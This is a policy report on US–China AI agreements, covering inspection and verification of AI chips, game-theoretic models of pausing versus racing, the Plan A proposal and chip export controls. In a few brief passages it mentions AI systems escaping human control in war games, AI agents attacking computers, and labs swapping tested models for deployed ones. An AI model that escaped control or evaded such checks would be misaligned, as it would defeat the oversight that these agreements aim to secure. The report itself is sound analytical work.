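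People may reveal cheating that hardware misses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The hardware could give firmer evidence, but a state could probably get round it until engineers have solved a long list of problems. The paper also warns that inspection tools could leak secrets or concentrate power, and calls for safeguards against both.

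A laboratory could submit a safer version of a model for testing and use another one. Some chips can already seal off part of their memory and run only approved code there, so an inspector could confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same without copying either. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this check soon but doubted that existing chips could be secured against a well-resourced state. Even a test of the deployed model can miss dangers, because the science of testing AI models is young. Scher and Thiergart also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day do the inspecting and report only whether the rules had been kept. If the two governments could agree on whose AI to trust, this would partly solve Coe and Vaynman's problem.

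Most of the more discreet methods need years of development. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location reporting built into new chips was at least two years away. A separate security processor, in a casing that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Researchers were still publishing new designs in mid-2026. Until such devices exist and have survived serious attempts to break them, governments can make up for much of the missing technology by sending inspectors, which makes checking possible sooner but exposes more information.

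### What a full inspection system would look like

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies heavily on inspectors visiting in person. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Further training of older models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

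Each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a registered facility. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any movement of chips two weeks in advance. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. A technical body would coordinate the work under an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

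The drafters chose 16 chips because a group of that size would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. Finding small sites matters because a container of 100 H100s would get there in just under four months, and a hidden hall of 10,000 in little more than a day. Satellites become reliable at detecting sites at around 10,000 chips. For anything smaller, the draft relies on sales records, domestic police, informers and spies. The drafters admit that this may not be enough if a government sabotages the search on its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the same gap, since their analysis does not cover how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement at home.

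Better algorithms would widen the gap. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a cluster one ninth the size could do the same job, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. It would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research, which raises the separate worry that verification would extend state monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that publishing verification methods could help people evade them.

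The draft does better at catching cheating than at protecting secrets, which are Coe and Vaynman's two conditions. A company that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would have to show officials all of its training code and data. The draft requires this access to be supervised and logged, and it forbids inspectors to take away storage devices, but the drafters concede that sensitive information might still leak. Leaked secrets would be worth less while the agreement kept anyone from using them to build a larger model. They would become valuable again as soon as it collapsed, which is when an American government would least want China to have them.

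The drafters also worry about breakout, the secret or sudden abandonment of the limits to gain a lead. Gathering the chips in a few known places would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. But a government could still seize its own data centres and start training quickly. If the two powers instead scrapped both their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, even though this would shorten the warning time.

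### Why the warning time shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country would have to detect cheating and respond. Two countries pause their work on more capable AI when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stands still, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause. It takes longer than the six-month lead because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

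An agreement has to pass two tests. Cheating must not pay, and the monitoring that prevents it must not cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Let C be a country's payoff from cooperating, R its payoff from an open race and T its payoff from a breakout that nobody answers in time. Monitoring of intensity m produces m findings a month on average when there is cheating to find, so a cheater escapes notice for w months with probability e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if

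C ≥ R + e^(−mw)(T − R)

which rearranges to m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures how tempting a breakout is. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it will pay for at most (C − R)/η units. The agreement can hold only if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

for both countries, or more exactly, if the larger of the two left-hand sides is no greater than the smaller of the two right-hand sides. Gan's example sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27. Then ξ is about 0.383, the most that either country will pay for is 0.056 findings a month, and the warning time w must be at least 6.89 months.

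However, w does not stay at 12 months, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, their stock of chips doubles every six months. The visible gap between their best AI models stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more computing power.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Can the agreement hold? |
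|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In the basic example, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the date falls to month 10.9. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, and that commitment is checked too, the date moves to month 25.5 because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. The five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal that Gan uses as a test case, would need much better terms than the basic example.

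A pause would also become harder to police if China narrowed its gap with the United States. In the basic example, the follower's own research is very weak, equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its chips. China's is presumably stronger. A follower that was six months behind but had as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and preventing a breakout would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could never begin at the basic price of monitoring, but it could at half that price.

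These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the national payoffs, and the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. That may be too pessimistic, since in the example a leader that noticed nothing for all 36 months would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. In other ways the model is lenient, requiring only that cheating should bring no gain on average. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed to meet that standard would have just a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. By Gan's formula, a government that insisted on a 90% chance would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

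The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. If Gan assigns the two governments the much higher risks of catastrophe used in the rest of the model, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than return to such a dangerous race. At the basic price, the agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a restart less dangerous and before the warning time gets too short.

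Gan's monitoring cost also covers only resources and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman think matter most. Including them would probably make the end date earlier, while slower growth in computing power would make it later. The warning time shrinks because chips accumulate, so a treaty that froze the number of chips would remove this cause, although better algorithms could still shorten the time. Gan's result is therefore a reason to negotiate over chip production as well as how chips may be used.

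### Which agreements need checking?

The incident channel needs almost none of this checking, because a government that received a false or late warning would be no worse off than it is today without a channel. If the two sides add penalties for failing to report incidents, as a Chinese account linked to state television expected, they will need some way to learn about unreported ones. Some of these will come to light anyway, since a swarm of AI agents that attacks foreign computers leaves victims who can complain.

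Statements of principle are hard to check, but governments agree to them anyway, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. Satellite images cannot show whether a human or a program made the final decision in a command post. Without checks, anyone who wants to ignore such a statement can do so, but governments give up little by agreeing to it, and it may still influence how officers write their procedures.

Exchanging methods for testing models requires no checking either, because each side can try the other's methods on its own systems. But if one government wants to rely on the other's test results, it has to know that the tests were genuine and were run on the right model. The hardware for confirming this is not yet good enough to keep out a hostile state.

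Verified limits on development depend on all of it. If a worldwide treaty on red lines were a political declaration, it could do without inspections, as UNESCO's Recommendation does. A binding ban on particular uses of AI would be among the hardest agreements to check, because the same chips and often the same software serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

Verification has not been a real obstacle to what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, but it is an obstacle to verified limits. If engineers produced a cheap, reliable inspection device that revealed no secrets, such limits would become clearly more likely, provided both governments preferred a shared pause to a race. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that rivals would always reach a deal if openness did not conflict with security, but this result depends on the assumption that both lose by arming. American and Chinese leaders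 may not see AI that way, and the 2025 agreement's drafters accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Leaving surveillance out of the negotiations would hardly change any of this. A million chips would still be missing, and the warning time would still shrink as new data centres opened. The Chinese state's secrecy makes inspection harder, and Beijing would have an extra reason to keep foreigners out of any data centre that also served its police. Washington would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to one that served its intelligence agencies.

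## Would either government accept limits while racing the other?

Reliable inspections would help little if either government preferred a race to a shared pause. That preference depends on how much a government hopes to gain by winning and how much it fears an AI system that nobody can control. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when limits would be worth accepting.

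### Two games with different answers

Suppose each government either restrains its AI companies or lets them race. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers mean outcomes a government prefers, and each pair lists the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that if China holds back, Washington's payoff is 3 for holding back and 4 for racing, and that if China races, it is 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing is better for Washington either way, and Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

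The second game swaps two of the payoffs. Shared restraint is now worth 4 to each side and racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the lone racer might lose control of the AI it builds.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the best answer to a rival that races, but restraint is now the best answer to restraint. Let p be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that China will restrain itself. On average, restraint is then worth

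4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. At 60%, the expected payoff is 2.8 for restraint and 2.6 for racing, while at 40% it is 2.2 for restraint and 2.4 for racing. Two governments that both want a pause can therefore end up racing because each thinks the other probably will.

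Fear of disaster can turn the first game into something like the second. Suppose that racing by either side or both carries a risk of catastrophe that lowers each government's payoff by x points on average. In the first game, a lone racer would then get 4 − x, while each government would still get 3 if both held back. The same calculation as before gives a trust threshold of 1/x, which is 50% if x is 2 and 25% if x is 4. If x is below 1, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

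### Restraint without trust

Even in the first game, governments may hold back if they expect to play it again. Suppose that they choose afresh every year, and that both promise to restrain themselves until one catches the other racing, and then to race for good. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating for a year gains 1 point. With probability q the rival notices, and the cheater then gets 2 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if

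qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

or q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is 0.9, an 11% chance of detection is enough to keep both sides honest. When δ is 0.6, it takes 67%. Below 0.5, even certain detection fails.

This is how verification could save an agreement between governments that do not trust each other at all. But δ also has to include the chance that a cheated government will still be able to retaliate the next year. An American president who discovered extra Soviet missiles could order more American ones. If the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) gains a permanent advantage, though, the other country will have no chance to retaliate.

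Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview that his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). A government that shared this view would have little reason to give up a lead now for rewards in the 2030s, and the shrinking warning time in Gan's model would make that government even more nervous.

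### Which game are they playing?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model when a state would find it in its own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers. Whether stopping is in a state's interest depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much of the benefit goes to the winner, how sure anyone can be of building superintelligence, and how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.

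If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing any assurance from each other. If they care much more about winning, both race. Between these extremes, both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the second game. The leader may also pause out of caution while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A smaller prize for the winner and doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain.

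Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue it is growing as people become more worried. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. American polls are also weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership judges the danger.

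Both payoff tables also assume that each government prefers shared restraint to a shared race. A government that expects to win may prefer the race. If Washington thought a race was worth 3.5 to it and shared restraint only 3, neither trust nor inspectors would change its mind. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders think roughly this way, since they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. American leaders can be just as confident because they are ahead now, so both governments can expect to win even though at most one of them can be right.

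The two governments may also have different payoffs, and the second game requires fear on both sides. If Beijing had the payoffs in the first table and Washington those in the second, Beijing would race in any single round, and Washington, knowing this, would race too.

### How large is the American lead?

American confidence has some basis. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

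Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% a month earlier and 10–15% over the previous year. By October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

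A small gap in test scores can mean a long delay in a race. In early 2026, open-weight models (which anyone can download) trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index. That is only about 5% of a leading model's score, but Epoch AI equates it with a delay of four months. For an agreement to pause, the delay matters more than the score gap because it indicates how soon the follower could catch up.

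The gap also changes a lot. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, behind only two American models. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. The reasons included export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. But China has more companies to fall back on. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers, any of which might produce the next surprise.

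The United States has a firmer advantage in compute. American companies can use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies have had to use limited computing power more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes, for instance, how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules.

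American companies are also clearly spending on a scale that their Chinese rivals would struggle to match. The Stanford index puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, has announced investments of more than $53 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, and counts of private investment miss much of what the Chinese state spends.

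### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans assume that China is racing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has strengthened the case that China is racing by publishing a roadmap to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites the roadmap as evidence that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage.

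Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's government does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in looser regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

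Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Chinese companies are competing to build better models, and Wu's roadmap shows that at least one of them has superintelligence in mind. But the state's published priorities look different. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should be using AI by 2027 and 2030, an odd focus for a government that expects the first superintelligence to be decisive. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* allows for a middle path between racing to the frontier and concentrating on adoption, and adds that different Chinese institutions may be taking different approaches.

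Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall's group have the stronger case on the public evidence, which gives little sign that the Chinese government has committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. However, a government that planned to race in secret would not announce it. Chinese intentions could also change quickly if the leadership came to believe Kokotajlo's dates.

Washington's decision depends on p in the second game, the probability it assigns to Chinese restraint. An administration that puts this below 50% will race even if it would much rather pause, and Chinese leaders who see America racing will lower their own estimate of American restraint. Rendall and colleagues worry that a false belief that China is racing could lead China to race. They point out that Washington hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

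### What would a pause cost each side?

A country that stops alone while ahead gives its rival time to catch up, and risks losing the lead that would let it slow down safely later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, then use some of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan relies on China doing nothing while America pulls ahead, and on the American government actually using its lead for safety when the time came.

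If the United States paused alone, it may lose less of its lead over China than it seems. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. If that contribution is large, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

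Kokotajlo suggests that American companies could use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He tentatively guesses that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50% and let China catch up only a little. Nobody has tested this, and Chinese companies that lost an American source of ideas might prove better at inventing their own than anyone expected.

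For the follower, a pause that keeps everyone where they are would make its inferiority official and end any chance of overtaking the leader. But it would also prevent the outcome the follower should fear most, a rival with superintelligence while it has none. As the follower loses hope of winning, it has more to gain from a deal and the leader has less, so the two governments may never want an agreement at the same time. A narrower gap would leave Washington with less of a lead to give up, but in Roussel and colleagues' model the temptation to sprint is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal.

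### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to design a deal that both governments would accept is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
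| After the deal | They take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Huge numbers of these AI systems work, under guard, on how to make superintelligence safe |
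| 2040 | Development resumes and leads to superintelligence |

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt dangerous AI progress until it is safe to continue, with no set restart date. Plan A predicts that a long halt would collapse, so it would let development continue. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Chips installed after the deal would be easy for the rival country to destroy if the deal broke down. Each country's chips might need a regular code from the other to keep working. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach. This would partly solve the problem of chips piling up during a pause.

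Plan A can tolerate some cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The 98.5% figure looks optimistic compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that a million chips, about 5% of the current stock, would stay missing. By 2029, though, the total stock would be much larger, so those chips would be a smaller share of it.

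To prefer Plan A, Washington would have to value safety above its lead in algorithms, the methods that make models better, because Chinese companies could read the published research. The deal would lock in the US advantage in compute. Kokotajlo thinks Americans who doubt that AI could escape control should still want the plan, since a race might start a world war or let one company or president take over the country. Washington would also need to be confident that inspectors could catch a serious violation and that the next president would not abandon the agreement.

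Beijing would prefer a deal to racing only if one of two beliefs changed. Chinese leaders might themselves come to fear losing control of AI, perhaps after more incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents. Or they might conclude that America's compute will keep it ahead, which would make an enforced tie better for China than losing. Kokotajlo expects them to reach the second conclusion eventually, and guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

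Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes what is probably the most damaging criticism. The terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can trade concessions until both sides are satisfied. That works only if some deal would leave each government better off than it expects to be if it keeps racing. If both expect to win, there may be no such deal.

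People also disagree about whether cheating would benefit China. The paper puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that China would not bother to cheat. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's site that slowing America would benefit China even if the project failed. That is a fair point about a government that cares mainly about its position relative to America, though such a government would also have a strong reason not to get caught and lose the deal.

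The scenario assumes away American reluctance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". He and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then approach China.

His best evidence that governments could change course comes from about 100 war games the group has run. The players representing the two countries have quite often agreed to shut AI down together, but usually after a superintelligent system had already escaped. War games show only what participants think leaders would do. Still, these suggest that fear can overcome rivalry, though perhaps too late to help.

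### Which agreements does the race block?

The race could block verified limits by itself. A government that expects to win, and doubts that AI will escape human control, has no reason to sign even if the inspections are flawless. If neither government cared who led, cheating would gain them little and even mediocre inspections might be enough. The public evidence suggests that both governments lean toward racing. Trump has said that guardrails might make America lose its lead, and no Chinese leader has publicly offered to stop training larger models. Some Americans also want to win because they fear what an autocracy would do with superintelligence.

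But the two governments could accept limits while still racing. If both feared catastrophe more, they would need less trust in each other to agree. Better detection of violations could keep both within the limits even without trust, as long as neither thinks a lead of a few months would decide the race permanently.

The less demanding agreements barely affect the race. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel while their companies were competing just as hard as before, because a warning about a runaway system helps both countries without slowing either. Statements that humans should control nuclear weapons are just as compatible with racing. Exchanging methods for testing models is somewhat more delicate, since a good test for dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve them. Even so, no government gains when its rival loses control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues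 note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The American think tank IFP proposes that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid progress and to prepare methods of verification. This would be a step between exchanging tests and accepting limits. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A government gives up much less by preparing for limits than by accepting them, so it could take part while still racing, and it would have more options if its leaders later became frightened.

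How much the race would hinder a worldwide treaty on red lines depends on the red line. A binding ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval would restrict what the leading companies most want to do, and would probably meet the same resistance as verified limits. A ban on mass surveillance would not slow training, so the race gives neither government a reason to refuse it.

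## How far do chip export controls and mutual distrust stand in the way?

The United States tries to stay ahead in the AI race partly through export controls, which restrict the chips, tools and AI models that companies may sell or make available to China. Successive administrations have mostly tightened these controls since October 2022. Beijing wants them lifted, which would remove a Chinese grievance. But it would also change what each government wants from a deal, because the controls are part of the reason American leaders expect to win.

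### What Chinese companies can still get

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. A company must apply for a licence to send a restricted chip to China, and BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan as well as Nvidia in California.

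In early December 2026, the position was roughly this:

| What a Chinese company might want | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | No sales |
| Nvidia's H200, one generation older | Sales under licence, case by case |
| Advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Only under licence, wherever the subsidiary is |
| Large amounts of computing rented abroad | Only if the chips' supplier has a licence |
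| Advanced chipmaking machines | The US restricts exports, and senators want the Netherlands and Japan to match its rules |

BIS confirmed the rule on subsidiaries on 31 May. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months through a gap in enforcement, though Trump officials disputed that the gap existed.

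This year's biggest change to the controls concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on machines in Malaysia, and until November the controls on shipping chips did little to prevent it. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's points by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it has roughly 15,800 points, and the threshold is about 760 H200s.

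The rule counts linked data centres together, so a supplier can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

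A scandal had made chip export controls an urgent subject. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the affair would help three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the three bills needed only Scott's approval to be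 included in the defence bill, and that one of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Trump can offer to relax a Commerce Department rule when he meets Xi, but such a ban would be an act of Congress, which he would find much harder to trade away.

Chinese companies have bought few of the chips they are allowed to buy. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 in the interview AsiaOne reported after the Shenzhen summit. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A country that far behind would normally want the better foreign product, so the Chinese government may be discouraging purchases, as it did in 2025 with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. Companies may also have preferred renting better chips abroad to importing older ones. If so, easier licences for the H200 would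 be a poor concession to offer Beijing. Blackwell chips, rented computing and chipmaking machines would be worth much more.

### Would China demand relief, or refuse to talk?

Chip export controls could block an agreement in two ways. China might refuse to accept limits on its AI until Washington lifted the controls. It might also decide that safety talks are themselves a way to contain it, in which case even a generous easing of the controls might not persuade it to agree.

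No Chinese official appears to have publicly made chip relief a condition of the AI talks in 2026. The closest statement came on 20 October, after Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson urges the United States to revoke its discriminatory measures and, in the same sentence, hopes that it will "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". The spokesperson was complaining about the treatment of Chinese AI companies, and neither mentioned chips nor threatened to leave the dialogue if Washington refused.

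In trade talks, however, Beijing has already bargained for relief from export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and after the Busan meeting each government suspended its new rules for a year. A Chinese promise to limit AI training would also be a large concession, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to make it without getting something in return. The warning line and the statements of principle were much smaller concessions, so they gave China less to bargain with.

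Chinese policy already reflected a fear of containment in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposes technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures", and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It treats access to technology as part of AI governance, while American officials prefer to keep the two subjects separate.

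Chinese officials have made the same argument against each new control. After the step against foreign subsidiaries in the spring, a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the new restrictions economic coercion that unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing may well regard US appeals to AI safety as a pretext too.

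Yet Guo spoke warmly of the dialogue itself. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September he placed it within a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The public statements therefore show that Beijing sees the chip controls as containment, but not that it sees the safety talks that way. That could change with the agenda. The Brookings Institution essay *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) warns against using the talks to press China to restrict open-source models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, and Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

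### The case for keeping the two subjects apart

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls and safety talks at the same time. He argues that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and that the talks should not cover the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him and agree. Both countries have their own reasons to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, and those reasons remain when they quarrel over chips.

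But McGuire also wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object to any such bargaining. They want officials and technical experts from both countries only to tell each other how they test for dangers and reduce them. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, where neither side's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's. They explicitly reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models.

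The events of 2026 are a fair test of whether talks can survive tighter controls, since the two happened side by side.

| Date | American step | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | BIS confirms the rule on subsidiaries | The leaders had agreed on a dialogue two weeks earlier, and China keeps to the plan |
| July | Lawmakers move to add three chip measures to the defence bill | China denounces the measures but does not cancel the dialogue |
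| September | Three security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models | The first session follows within two weeks, and the incident channel within three |
| October | Washington bars its civilian agencies from using Chinese AI | China protests and asks for good use of the dialogue |
| November | The rule on rented computing takes effect on the 19th | Trump and Xi meet the same day and, by Bessent's account, agree on humans in military AI |

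Beijing protested against US chip curbs in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that in November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also said it hoped for a return to consultation. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport that week, which Ng says Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

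So McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander are right about light agreements. Controls were tightened several times without stopping an incident channel. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen, saying the rule about humans in military operations had nothing to do with competition.

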